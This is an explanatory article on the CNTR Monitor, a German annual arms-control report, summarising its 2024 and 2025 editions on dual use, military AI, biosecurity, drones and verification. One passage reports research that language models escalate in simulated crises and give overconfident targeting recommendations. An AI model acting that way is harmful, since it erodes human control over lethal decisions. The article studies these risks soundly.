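# The CNTR Monitor: a German annual report on technology and arms control, 2024 to 2026

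## Who makes the CNTR Monitor and how an edition is built

The CNTR Monitor is a yearly report on what developments in science and technology mean for international security and arms control. A German research group, the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR), writes it and publishes it free online. Three editions have appeared. The 2024 edition focuses on dual use, which means that goods, software or knowledge with civilian purposes can also serve military or malicious ones. The 2025 edition is about artificial intelligence (AI) in global security, and the 2026 edition is about verification.

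Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession, transfer or use of weapons. Some agreements set numerical limits, such as New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that capped the strategic nuclear warheads each side could deploy. Others ban a whole class of weapon, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 do. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether states keep these commitments, and treaties provide for it in different ways. New START allowed on-site inspection. The chemical treaty has a standing international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, while the biological treaty has no organisation, as CNTR (2024) points out. Instruments alone do not settle whether a state has cheated, and VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a report from a Vienna disarmament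 centre, treats verification as a legal and political exercise as well as a technical one.

The Monitor has appeared during bad years for arms control. New START expired in February 2026, ending the last binding limit on deployed US and Russian strategic warheads, according to *Nuclear Modernization or Arms Race?*, a brief from ISSI, an institute in Islamabad. CNTR noted in the invitation to its latest launch, *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), that only a few treaties with formal verification arrangements are still in place.

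### How CNTR came about

CNTR grew out of a complaint about missing expertise. In December 2016 the federal research ministry, prompted by the German parliament, asked the German Council of Science and Humanities (Wissenschaftsrat) to evaluate the country's peace and conflict research. The Council sent written questions to 18 university and 17 non-university institutions, held interviews, and adopted its report, *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, in July 2019. It judged the field favourably overall, finding it well staffed in political science, its core discipline, and active in advising the federal government.

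The Council found that peace research in the natural and technical sciences had suffered a glaring loss of expertise in recent years and could no longer meet the massively increased demand for advice. To give this branch stable institutions, it wanted the federal and state governments to expand it at two or more sites where it was already established, with permanent senior posts (normally two per site) and fixed-term posts for younger researchers. It also wanted close ties to university research and teaching, above all in physics and computer science, and to the social scientists who make up most of the peace research field.

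Hesse was an obvious candidate. An article from Goethe University Frankfurt on the Council's findings listed it with Hamburg and Berlin among the strongest places for peace research, but identified a gap in the same technical branch. The Technical University of Darmstadt had one computer science professorship on war and peace, and according to the article, there was room for more.

CNTR followed in 2023 as a joint project of three Hessian institutions. It is led by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), a public foundation that dates from 1970 and has belonged to the Leibniz Association of research institutes since 2009. The partners are the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Justus Liebig University Giessen. When PRIF (2023) announced the cluster that September, Christopher Daase, the institute's deputy director and the project leader, described it and the new Darmstadt professorship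 in natural-science peace research that came with it as a contribution to carrying out the Council's 2019 recommendations. The Russian invasion of Ukraine was a more immediate motive. PRIF's project page, *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)*, opens with the invasion and the way drones, air defence and cyber operations had shown how far technology can shift the balance on a battlefield.

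The German Federal Foreign Office pays for the cluster. The project page gives the original term as January 2023 to December 2026, but PRIF (2025) gives it as 2023 to 2027. This arrangement only partly matches the Council's advice. A professorship is the sort of post the Council had in mind, but a cluster on temporary project funding falls short of the stable structure it asked for. The Foreign Office is also part of a government that the Monitor advises, which raises a question about independence that comes up again with the report's reception.

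Three research groups do the work. Two of them date from the start of the project, and each has one head from a partner university and one from PRIF:

- **Chemical and Biological Weapons Control.** Peter Schreiner, an organic chemist at Giessen, and Una Jakob of PRIF lead this group. It studies how advances in biology and chemistry could change military calculations about these weapons, and how they could strengthen the bans.
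- **Emerging Disruptive Technologies.** Its heads are Christian Reuter, a computer scientist at Darmstadt, and Niklas Schörnig, a political scientist and economist at PRIF. Its subjects run from hypersonic missiles and military robots to AI and quantum computers.
- **Science for Nuclear Diplomacy.** This group does not figure on the original project page but has its place on CNTR's current website beside the other two.

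A research area on arms control law supplements the groups. *Natural science and technical peace and conflict studies*, a 2020 paper by Reuter and several co-authors, discussed the Council's 2019 recommendations.

The group on emerging technologies faces the same problem in all three editions. PRIF considers numerical ceilings, the traditional tool of arms control, difficult or virtually impossible to apply to most of the technologies the group studies. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they have no comparable way to count an algorithm that anyone can copy. The group therefore asks how dangerous a technology might become in military hands, how verification would have to change to cope with it, and whether new technology could do some of the verifying.

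### What an edition contains

The 2024 edition runs to 103 pages in German. It opens with a one-page editorial, which Malte Göttsche and Daase sign as the cluster's two speakers. An eleven-page focus chapter then defines dual use, goes through the law on it, and introduces the concepts used in the rest of the volume.

Five chapters under the heading "Trends" follow, each six to eleven pages long. They cover AI, semiconductors and the military; drones; additive manufacturing (3D printing) in warfare; what AI means for biological risks; and how technical progress affects biosecurity. Two "Analyses" come next. One compares how states treat new military technologies in their national security strategies. The other examines the dual-use risks of genetically modifying oncolytic viruses, which attack cancer cells.

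A trend chapter surveys a technology, while an analysis works through one narrower problem. This distinguishes the two formats more than length does. The analyses are supposed to be longer, and the comparison of strategies is, at twenty pages, but the analysis on viruses is shorter than the longest trend chapter.

Dual use, the focus theme of the 2024 edition, frames the volume but takes up only eleven pages. Trends and analyses together fill about seven pages in ten, and a good deal of the edition is about drones and pathogens.

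A nine-page annex at the back of the book summarises treaties and other instruments. Three of its four parts cover biological weapons or biosecurity, one of them together with chemical weapons, and the fourth covers international initiatives on AI. Margin notes in the focus chapter refer readers to the annex, for example to a short introduction to the Biological Weapons Convention when the chapter first mentions it. The glossary explains terms such as AI model weights, red teaming (probing an AI model for harmful behaviour), nucleotides and mass spectrometry, evidently because biologists may not know computer science and diplomats may not know either field. The volume ends with an index.

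Later editions also combine one theme with other trends. The 2025 edition again covered drones and compared states' technology preferences. It also included a chapter on new types of nuclear reactor, a subject with no counterpart in 2024. Additive manufacturing is not among the topics PRIF highlighted in its announcement. The Monitor chooses its technologies afresh each year, so a given technology may not appear in every edition.

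### Editors, authors and reviewers

CNTR produces the Monitor in-house. Göttsche and Daase edited the 2024 edition, and Elisabeth Waczek, who is responsible for knowledge transfer at PRIF, handled the copy and typesetting. In 2025 Kadri Reis, a researcher in the group on chemical and biological weapons, joined Göttsche and Daase as third editor. PRIF lists sixteen authors for that edition, from PRIF and the two partner universities. They include all three editors and three of the four heads of the original research groups.

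In CNTR's *Editorial* (2024), the editors thank two scientists, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the microbiologist Kathryn Nixdorff, for their "review" of earlier versions of the trend and analysis chapters. The German text calls this *Kommentierung*, or commenting. Neither version mentions the focus chapter in the thanks. Two named experts from relevant disciplines therefore read most of the technical content, which is more than many policy reports can show. However, the 2024 imprint does not mention anonymous peer review, and the process differs from a scientific journal's. Readers can check claims using the numbered references in the text.

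According to the 2024 editorial, the Monitor is intended for policymakers, practitioners, researchers and the interested public. Göttsche said the 2025 edition's recommendations were addressed to politics, professional practice and the scientific community.

CNTR published the first two editions in full in both German and English. The 2025 edition came as a PDF and an accessible web version, according to *CNTR Monitor 2025*, a notice from PEASEC, Reuter's research group in Darmstadt. CNTR licenses the text under Creative Commons CC-BY-ND 4.0, according to its *Terms*. Anyone may share unaltered copies with attribution, but needs permission to publish an adaptation, including a translation.

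That restriction has mattered more since 2026, because CNTR published the third edition only in English, with a German summary of the main findings and recommendations. English gives the report a wider audience abroad, but German readers in parliament and the press now have to rely on the summary or read a technical volume in a foreign language. PRIF's *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern* (2026) announced the edition as available on 3 November 2026, two days before an online launch with editors and authors. Göttsche is again a co-editor.

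| Edition | Title | Publication | Editors | Focus theme | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Perspektiven auf Dual Use* ("Perspectives on Dual Use") | November 2024 | Malte Göttsche, Christopher Daase | Dual use | German and English |
| 2025 | *New Realities of AI in Global Security* | 6 November 2025 | Malte Göttsche, Kadri Reis, Christopher Daase | AI in global security | German and English |
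| 2026 | *Verification in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* | 3 November 2026 | Malte Göttsche with at least one co-editor | Verification | English, with a German summary |

### Beside the SIPRI Yearbook and UNIDIR's Watchtower

The best-known annual in this field is the Yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a much bigger undertaking than the CNTR Monitor. The 2026 volume, the 57th, has 768 pages and covers armed conflict, military spending, the arms trade, arms production and arms control in 2025 (SIPRI, 2026). SIPRI's findings also regularly make the news. In June 2026, ntv's *Friedensforscher warnen vor neuem nuklearen Wettrüsten der Atommächte* (2026) reported SIPRI's assessment that all nine nuclear powers had modernised and developed their arsenals over the previous year.

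Both publications are annual, but they use the year differently. The Yearbook's chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), for example, goes through the diplomacy of 2025 forum by forum, with footnotes to the United Nations documents. It reports that the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons met for ten days, that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states insisting on the word "lethal", and that 96 states took part in two days of consultations in New York. Its working definition of AI is broad, a catch-all term for a family of computational techniques, because the chapter is about what governments did about AI.

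The CNTR Monitor, by contrast, begins its chapters with what a technology can do and then turns to regulation. Its glossary has separate entries for neural networks, decision trees, evolutionary algorithms and symbolic AI. The Yearbook is more useful for finding out where the talks on autonomous weapons stood at the end of 2025, while the Monitor is more useful for understanding why a particular technology worries arms controllers and what it suggests Germany and others could do.

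The Monitor's stated purpose is closer to that of the Science and Technology Watchtower, a newer project at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). On a page from May 2026, UNIDIR (2026) describes the Watchtower's task as identifying emerging technology developments and analysing their risks and opportunities for disarmament and security, which is almost a description of the Monitor too. UNIDIR is a United Nations body, while CNTR is funded by one government. UNIDIR presents the Watchtower as monitoring and doesn't mention a yearly volume. CNTR publishes the Monitor each November, so it can't cover a development from December until most of a year later.

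## The 2024 edition on dual-use technology

Most of the technologies in the Monitor's first edition have large civilian markets. Daase, Göttsche, Jakob and Schörnig wrote the focus chapter with the international lawyer Thilo Marauhn. Their main complaint is that states have agreed on which purposes to forbid but not on who should judge a purpose, so each government largely decides for itself.

### Two meanings of dual use

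In the military sense, a good is dual-use if it has both a legitimate civilian use and a military use, which may also be lawful. Taken literally, that definition covers almost anything an army buys, so CNTR borrows a narrower test from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and related technology. Under this test, the item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities.

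Biology needs a different definition of dual use because the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright, so there is no lawful offensive use to contrast with civilian use. The definition instead distinguishes legitimate from malicious purposes. A weapons programme, a criminal or a terrorist may misuse useful work that scientists did in good faith. The most worrying cases are called dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results carry an immediate risk of misuse with potentially severe consequences.

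An early case dates from 2001, when Australian scientists published an experiment on controlling the country's mice. They had tried to make the animals infertile but accidentally removed their immunity to mousepox, which raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox in humans. In 2011 and 2012, a worldwide dispute broke out after groups in the United States and the Netherlands set out to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between ferrets, to judge its pandemic potential. Critics said such work could help create the danger it was meant to prevent.

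### Who judges the purpose

Suppose an inspector finds a vaccine against a biological warfare agent. The state may want it to protect its population from an attack, or to protect its own troops while they carry one out. Because the same vaccine serves both purposes, the law has to cover the intended use as well as the object. Intent leaves far more room for interpretation, and somebody must have the authority to apply a rule about it.

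The biological and chemical weapons conventions use a general purpose criterion, which bans agents by their intended purpose and not only by a list of substances. The chemical convention exempts chemicals intended for purposes it does not prohibit, and the biological one allows agents for protective and other peaceful purposes. Both also require the types and quantities to fit the peaceful purpose, which is a more objective check. Testing vaccines easily justifies a small sample but not a large stockpile. The criterion also brings new agents under the ban automatically, and CNTR considers it the reason the two treaties could become comprehensive.

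The criterion is difficult to apply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has only a limited role in applying it, and interpretation is left largely to the member states. The biological treaty has no such organisation, and an attempt to add a verification system failed in 2001. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons away from non-state actors. According to the focus chapter, this was an attempt to give the Council control of both rule-making and decisions, and it had limited success.

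The five researchers call the result an imbalance between internationally agreed criteria and national powers of decision. They think the most promising remedy would be objective criteria that leave less room for interpretation without narrowing the ban, but they expect these to be hard to agree on and don't propose any new ones. Agreement may be difficult because the existing test of types and quantities suits stockpiles but is little help with software or knowledge.

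### Export controls and research rules

Most conventional weapons technology is not banned, and states rely instead on export controls, the national licensing rules for sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Governments coordinate these rules through informal groups such as Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group. In the Australia Group, 42 countries and the EU harmonise their controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It dates from 1985, after it emerged that Iraq had built its chemical weapons partly with legal imports. None of these arrangements is legally binding, and according to CNTR, alliance interests often took priority over arms control.

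The items that belong on a control list change over time. During the Cold War, export restrictions covered computer processors that are now too weak to be a concern. Today the United States and other Western countries try to keep the newest chip-making technology from China and Russia so that these rivals stay at least a generation behind. Regimes such as Wassenaar therefore revise their lists, dropping obsolete items and adding new ones with particular military value.

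Keeping up has become harder because advanced technology, which often moved from military programmes into civilian life during the Cold War, has more often moved from civilian to military use since the 1990s, especially in microelectronics and telecommunications. Baldwin (2024), in *Critical Dual-Use Technologies*, a report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, described the same reversal in the month the Monitor appeared. Civilian firms want to sell abroad, and large production runs make their goods cheaper for armies too, so every restriction has an economic cost at home.

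Restrictions also cause resentment abroad. The biological, chemical and nuclear treaties all commit their members to both non-proliferation and peaceful cooperation, and some states see the Australia Group as discriminatory. The dispute extends beyond that group. SIPRI notes that a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses highlighted many states' criticism of export control regimes and national controls.

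Germany has mostly left the oversight of dual-use research to scientists. In 2014 the German Ethics Council recommended measures including a legally binding framework for research of concern. The German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, preferred self-regulation, citing the constitutional freedom of research. Their approach prevailed, and since 2022 their recommendations have applied to all disciplines. The focus chapter describes both positions without endorsing either, but suggests that technologies with severe security effects may need new institutions.

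### AI and the military

Thomas Reinhold of PRIF wrote the chapter on AI, semiconductors and the military. He explains that almost all current AI uses artificial neural networks, an idea from the 1940s that became practical only with cheap and powerful chips. He compares Nvidia's GB200 unit, which performs 45 trillion operations a second, with an iPhone 14, which performs about 1.4 trillion in short bursts. (The German text prints the GB200 figure a trillion times too high.) Data centres run tens or hundreds of thousands of such units and can draw more than 100 megawatts. Unlike software, which is easy to copy, these installations are expensive and hard to hide.

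Reinhold takes his military examples from wars involving Ukraine and Israel. Ukraine adopted AI as the need arose and tested it in the field, including to predict troop movements, while Israel had built it into its military procedures over a longer period. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems mark people and objects as potential targets, according to the investigations by *+972 Magazine* and *The Guardian* that Reinhold cites. In both wars AI mainly helps planners by merging data from many sensors and shortening the time between spotting a target and firing. Reinhold also covers AI in autonomous weapons, cyber operations and nuclear early warning. In early warning, even a system that only filters data could contribute to accidental escalation. Much of his evidence comes from journalism, and one reference is a manufacturer's product page, so it shows what armies are attempting more reliably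 than how well the systems work.

Reinhold's best argument is about human control. An officer may take the final decision, but by then the system has made countless small choices about what to filter out and what to show. Nobody specified those choices explicitly, and the officer can't see them. Methods for explaining an AI system's output fall far short of human reasoning, and they usually reduce speed and performance, which are why armies want AI. He therefore doubts that such methods will spread without binding law. He wants talks on military AI to start from the questions diplomats already ask about autonomous weapons: human control, responsibility, compatibility with international law and the danger to stability between opponents.

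He sees some hope for regulation through hardware, because the supply chain for advanced chips is extremely concentrated, above all in Taiwan, and computing power can be measured. His model is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which he says made total computing power a basis for US export controls. This is the weakest part of the chapter, because the order used computing power mainly to decide which developers had to report to the government, as another chapter in the same volume describes, while the chip export controls rested on separate rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Computing power is still the kind of objective criterion that the focus chapter asks for, but it measures a system's size and not its purpose.

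Reinhold also wrote that experts disputed whether AI with human-like general abilities could be achieved at all, citing only an article from 2020. Such outright doubt now seems outdated. Experts still argue about when such AI will arrive and how to define it, but by late 2026 leading models were carrying out long tasks on their own.

### AI and biological risk

Kadri Reis begins her chapter on AI and biology with the benefits. AI can help health authorities notice outbreaks early, predict which new strains are dangerous and speed up drug discovery. She then sorts the risky tools into three groups: large language models, biological design tools and AI that automates laboratory work.

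The first two, language models and design tools, change the risk in different ways, as CNTR shows in a figure adapted from a 2023 paper by Jonas Sandbrink. Language models may increase the number of people able to cause harm, because they gather scattered knowledge and explain it in plain words. Design tools, which help to create new proteins, may increase the worst harm that a skilled person could cause. They may also weaken the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. These companies compare orders with the DNA of known pathogens, and a newly designed sequence might not match any of it.

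Reis reports that studies up to early 2024, including an experiment at the RAND Corporation, suggested that the language models of the time did not significantly increase the risk. But she notes that critics had attacked the design and statistics of this research, and she points to a publication bias. Reassuring results can be published, while results that show how a model could do damage may look too dangerous to release. This bias is a good reason to distrust a run of reassuring studies, including later ones.

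In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and did not prove that the model was dangerous, but a developer could no longer treat the low risk estimate of 2024 as settled. Reis's description of language models as mostly limited to text is also out of date, as is her description of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by using other tools, as a newer approach in automated science.

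Her recommendations mostly come from other experts, in particular from a 2023 report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation. She recommends that developers test models before release and weigh open access against security, perhaps with identity checks for users of the more powerful models. Her firmest advice concerns the ordering of synthetic DNA, the point where a digital design becomes a physical substance. Leading suppliers already screened customers and orders voluntarily and wanted a legal basis for doing so. Executive Order 14110 required federally funded researchers in the United States to use screened suppliers, and Reis noted that the EU had no such rules. She also presented the order's reporting duties for powerful models as new requirements, but they lasted little more than a year.

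### Drones, 3D printing and biosecurity

Schörnig's chapter on drones mainly describes how cheap drones overtook expensive ones. Large armed drones did well in the 2000s and 2010s against opponents with weak air defences, but they are easy to shoot down and soon played almost no role in Ukraine. Small drones replaced them, many based on civilian designs, and Ukraine announced plans to build a million in 2024. A single Patriot interceptor costs more than five million dollars, so even a rich defender can run out of money or missiles. The German government does not count single-use attack drones as drones, so a treaty on "drones" could leave out the most important ones. Schörnig sees little prospect of new limits and calls investment in a broad range of drone defences a duty.

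Liska Suckau separates two uses of 3D printing in war. Armies print spare parts near the front, which she does not consider destabilising. Volunteers, rebels and extremists print weapons and equipment, which worries her more because designs travel freely online. Export controls can't stop desktop printers, which are simple and available everywhere, but they could restrict industrial machines. Within the EU, only Spain had specific national controls, on machines able to print explosives, and she suggests that Germany and others could act before that technology matures. For small arms, she points to a UN expert group set up in June 2024, whose measures might later extend to other printed weapons.

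Reis's second chapter, on biosecurity, surveys ways of detecting pathogens and of tracing who made them. Engineers leave traces of their habits in their genetic designs, so software can sometimes match a modified organism to a laboratory. A convincing match could deter attackers, but it could also mislead, since someone might imitate another laboratory's habits to incriminate it. Reis describes the method as still at an early stage, but thinks it could give talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention a scientific basis.

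The technologies in these chapters also supplied the subject of a panel in Berlin a year later, according to BAKS's *Deutsches Forum Sicherheitspolitik 2025*.

### What twelve governments say they want

For the longest piece in the volume, Abdullah Kasim Korkusuz, Reinhold, Schörnig and Suckau analysed 19 national security strategies to find out which technologies governments consider important for their security. The strategies came from twelve countries: Belgium, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Poland, Russia, Spain, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team chose the countries for variety but needed documents in English or another language it could code, which ruled out China. The summary in the English web version, CNTR's *Perspectives on Dual Use* (2024), gives the period as 2017 to 2023. The German method section gives the starting year as 2016,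 although the earliest strategy it discusses is from 2017.

The team listed technologies in advance and extended the list during several rounds of trial coding, ending with 18 categories and 159 subcategories. It recorded a hit for a country in a category if the country's strategies mentioned that category at all.

| Country | Categories mentioned, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 17 |
| Spain, United Kingdom | 15 each |
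| United States | 14 |
| Poland, Russia | 13 each |
| France | 11 |
| Japan, Netherlands | 10 each |
| Pakistan | 8 |
| Belgium | 7 |
| Germany | 5 |

All twelve countries mention computing, communications and improved conventional forces, and all but Japan mention quantum technology. Only South Korea mentions human enhancement, meaning devices or drugs that improve soldiers' abilities. The countries often mention AI, but as a catchword with few concrete applications. The team worries more about the open interest in offensive cyber tools, which could feed an arms race. They also found no common Western or NATO position, as American priorities look more like Russia's than like Germany's.

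These results need careful handling because a strategy is a public statement, and a short list may reflect a short or general document. The team found no mention of unmanned systems and robots for the United States, yet two other chapters of the same edition describe Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of autonomous drones. The comparisons between countries are also questionable. The team places South Korea among the countries closest to Germany, but in their table it is the furthest away, with twelve categories that Germany does not mention. They may have weighted the mentions, but they don't explain how.

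The 2024 edition's remark about AI developers is also out of date. The team saw some reluctance among Western developers to let armies use their products, and cited the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. They expected that this might change, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. CNTR returned to the subject of national technology preferences in 2025.

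### Cancer therapy as a test case

The last chapter applies the idea of dual-use research of concern to the use of oncolytic viruses against cancer, a field with obvious benefits. Before 2010 the main American trial register listed 15 clinical studies of these viruses, and by March 2024 there were 188. Researchers modify the viruses to make them work better, and Reis asks what else that knowledge could be used for.

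Her answer depends on how directly the findings would apply to a dangerous pathogen. She ranks the viruses in four levels, from relatives of possible pandemic agents at the top to viruses that cannot spread between people unaided at the bottom. She worries more about changes that a virus passes on to its descendants than about temporary ones, and more about general methods than about those that work for a single virus. Detailed public protocols and machine-learning tools add to the risk because they reduce the expertise a newcomer needs.

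Based on this ranking, Reis suggests that researchers work, where possible, with viruses unrelated to potential pandemic agents and choose modifications that the virus can't pass on. Funders could favour other cancer treatments if these offer similar benefits without the same risk. She calls her suggestions speculative and grants that cancer researchers know their field and have good reasons for their choices. Her caution is fair, since she does not compare how well the safer options work for patients, which a doctor would want to know first. She also leaves the decisions to researchers and funders, in line with the German preference for self-regulation, and does not say who should step in if they choose the riskier virus.

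## The 2025 edition on artificial intelligence in global security

Two of the five trend chapters in the Monitor's first edition were about AI, which became the focus theme of the second edition. According to a summary from PEASEC, *New Realities of AI in Global Security* covers AI's effects on military planning and the strategic behaviour of states, its dual-use risks in biotechnology and chemical synthesis, and its potential use in verification. It also examines the competition for the chips that AI depends on.

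### Why the editors set doomsday aside

The editors limited the theme to AI that is already in use or close to it. In a press release on the science news service idw (2025), Göttsche said that gloomy visions of fully automated wars often dominate discussions of AI, and that CNTR wanted to look at technologies that exist or are about to arrive and make concrete recommendations. According to the release, the current hype makes the real opportunities and threats hard to judge, and the edition differs from long-term doomsday scenarios.

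This conflates fully automated war with the usual doomsday scenario, in which people lose control of extremely capable AI systems. A fully automated war doesn't require such systems. According to *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), a chapter in the annual German peace report Friedensgutachten, armies have been able to leave attack decisions entirely to machines for years, but have so far made only limited use of this option. Göttsche gave fully automated war as an example of a distant future, but whether it happened already depended partly on armies' restraint. Seven of the chapter's eleven authors had also written for the 2025 Monitor, and the chapter covers many of the same subjects.

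### Military planning and targeting

CNTR notes that AI already helps armies find and select targets, plan missions and organise supplies. It worries most that AI speeds up fighting, which can be destabilising. Commanders who expect the other side to strike within minutes have less time to check a warning and more reason to attack first.

The Friedensgutachten chapter describes some systems that recognise camouflage nets and alert an operator to a possible target. A human usually still decides whether to attack, but jamming makes this harder, because a remotely piloted drone is of little use once the enemy has cut its radio link. In Ukraine, operators steer drones through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed but limit range and flexibility. The alternative is a drone that finishes the attack by itself. The German manufacturer Helsing advertises its HX-2 drone as able to engage targets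 without a continuous data link. The advertisement shows what armies want to buy, though it doesn't prove that the drone works as described.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action, while a decision-support system recommends a target to a person. Most current uses that CNTR lists are decision support. SIPRI compared the two in 2025 and found gaps in existing policy frameworks. It gave governments three options for decision support: add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or make no targeted response. SIPRI recommended exploring whether a separate process is needed.

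Keeping a human in the loop may offer less protection than it seems to. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a think-tank paper, cites preliminary evidence that advanced language models escalate in simulated crises and make overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations. Even where human oversight formally exists, the system's opacity and people's tendency to trust machines may undermine it. Reinhold made much the same point in the 2024 Monitor. The simulations are the weaker evidence, because a model's behaviour in an invented crisis depends heavily on how the researchers set it up.

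CNTR concluded that AI needs new approaches to regulation. The peace report is more specific and favours "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical requirements into a system during its development, along with international standards and technical tools for verification. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes much further and calls for a moratorium. One of its conditions for lifting the moratorium is that military systems must not work at a speed or scale beyond what their users can mentally follow. This condition addresses the problem of speed more directly than design standards do, but it is also harder to get because armies buy these systems largely for their speed.

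### Biology and chemistry

CNTR warns that dual-use research with AI in biology and chemistry could make banned chemical and biological weapons easier to obtain. AI helps researchers discover and synthesise new molecules and can even run experiments on its own. A paper for the German Bundestag examines the fears about biology under much the same three headings that Reis used in the 2024 Monitor.

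Regulators can't simply look for dangerous designs because, according to the Friedensgutachten, a protein or genetic construct that seems harmless by itself may be harmful inside a living system. Biological design tools also have fewer safeguards than language models. Experts therefore propose several layers of protection, including controls on training data, limits on computing power, mandatory risk checks before use, and access only through a controlled interface. These measures would hinder open science and could strengthen the companies that own the tools. The interface works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

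The Biological Weapons Convention already covers agents designed with AI but still lacks a system for checking compliance. The peace report describes some progress in 2025, when the member states began negotiating text on a mechanism for scientific advice and on a new working group on verification. For political reasons, they had been unable to discuss verification for two decades. The report recommends that Germany support the advisory mechanism, examine uses of AI in verification, and contribute its own technical proposals and practical exercises. It describes consensus among the members as doubtful, partly because of the Russian delegation's tactics.

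### AI as an aid to inspectors

In the 2025 edition, CNTR expects AI to make verification more effective, mainly by evaluating more data than people can. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, operates more than 1,300 surveillance cameras, according to the Friedensgutachten. Commercial and state satellites can now photograph almost any point on Earth every few hours, and private groups can use many of the images too.

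AI can also help to monitor ceasefires and support peace missions. The first systems have already been used, according to the peace report, which cites a Monitor chapter by Fabian Unruh and Göttsche on examples of AI in monitoring and verification, but this evidence is early. Ceasefire monitors can often send a patrol to check a false alarm, whereas a false accusation of secret nuclear work is much harder to withdraw.

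False alarms are a serious problem because violations are rare. Suppose software checks 100 images a day from each of 1,300 cameras and wrongly flags one image in a thousand. Inspectors would get 130 false alarms a day, and years might pass without a real violation. They could make the software less sensitive, but then it would miss more violations. Developers also have few real examples for training and testing because violations are so rare.

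A state that wants to cheat can also use new technology. The journal article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a race between technologies that help states acquire nuclear weapons and technologies that improve detection. Better analysis may therefore give inspectors only a temporary advantage.

Even a correct result is useful only if governments accept it. A state accused on the basis of an algorithm will ask how it reached its result, and according to the peace report, methods for explaining AI decisions exist for only a few areas. The report suggests that Germany host a workshop to begin studying the opportunities and problems systematically, and that states invest early if they want a say in future verification systems. The workshop proposal is modest but sensible, since the states under inspection have to trust the tools too. In its 2026 edition,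 CNTR returned to the conditions for using AI.

### An arms race or an innovation race?

The chapter "Navigating AI in a Geopolitical Innovation Race" is about the language that governments use. Stefka Schmid, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter restate its argument in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (2025), a German article that draws heavily on the chapter. They object to the popular phrase "AI arms race" and prefer "geopolitical innovation race", by which they mean competition for technological supremacy between networks of companies, states and research institutions that also cooperate.

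| | Arms race | Geopolitical innovation race |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | One side's gain is the other's loss | Both sides can gain, though they can also both lose |
| Participants | States acting as single units | Networks of states, firms and researchers |
| Motives | Security | Security, economic growth and status |
| What AI is | A weapon | A key technology with many civilian and military uses |

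The chapter draws on 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. All three treat talent, patents and research results as national assets. American targets for chip production and Chinese incentives for early investment both reflect a belief that whoever moves first gains a lasting advantage. Yet all three also depend on foreign knowledge and global supply chains, which their strategies play down. Some Chinese documents mention AI weapons such as "killer bees", but the papers more often present AI as a source of growth or social change. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, which introduces the longer study behind the chapter, describes a middle ground where governments have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely use them.

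The three researchers want politicians to drop the arms race metaphor, discuss problems with more nuance, and strengthen international standards and regulation. They fear that a government that believes it is in an arms race will put speed before safety and ethics, so talk of a race can help create one.

This warning is useful, but the evidence has limits. The German article cites government documents from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and before the United States sharply tightened its chip export controls in October 2022. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the American state and industry have moved closer together since 2025. Strategy papers also show how governments want to present themselves, and the researchers say they are reconstructing how the participants imagine the race. A country's army may still be in an ordinary arms race over autonomous drones while its companies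 trade and publish with the rival's companies. Späth (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Great AI Game*, dividing the competition over AI into two contests with different rules and stakes.

CNTR warned that states could come into conflict over the resources needed to make chips, and that the race for AI supremacy creates new strategic dependencies. The Friedensgutachten states that control of computing power, chips, energy and critical raw materials is highly concentrated, and that important European suppliers such as ASML and Zeiss risk getting caught between the United States and China. It recommends that Germany and Europe build up their own AI skills, computing resources and supply chains.

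That advice is in some tension with the innovation race chapter. If every bloc builds its own supply chain, each will depend less on the others and have less reason to cooperate. Europe can reasonably want protection from American or Chinese pressure, but both countries justify their own programmes the same way.

### Reactors, mirror life, drones and national preferences

Outside its focus theme, the edition covers new types of nuclear reactor. The Friedensgutachten, a peace report, describes two problems they pose for arms control. Small modular reactors could greatly increase the number of sites that inspectors have to cover. Some new designs also use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel and just below the threshold for weapons-usable material, so a state would need little further work to cross it. Russia is the only commercial producer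 of HALEU. The Friedensgutachten advises against using HALEU in new reactors and recommends that the industry plan for inspections at the design stage.

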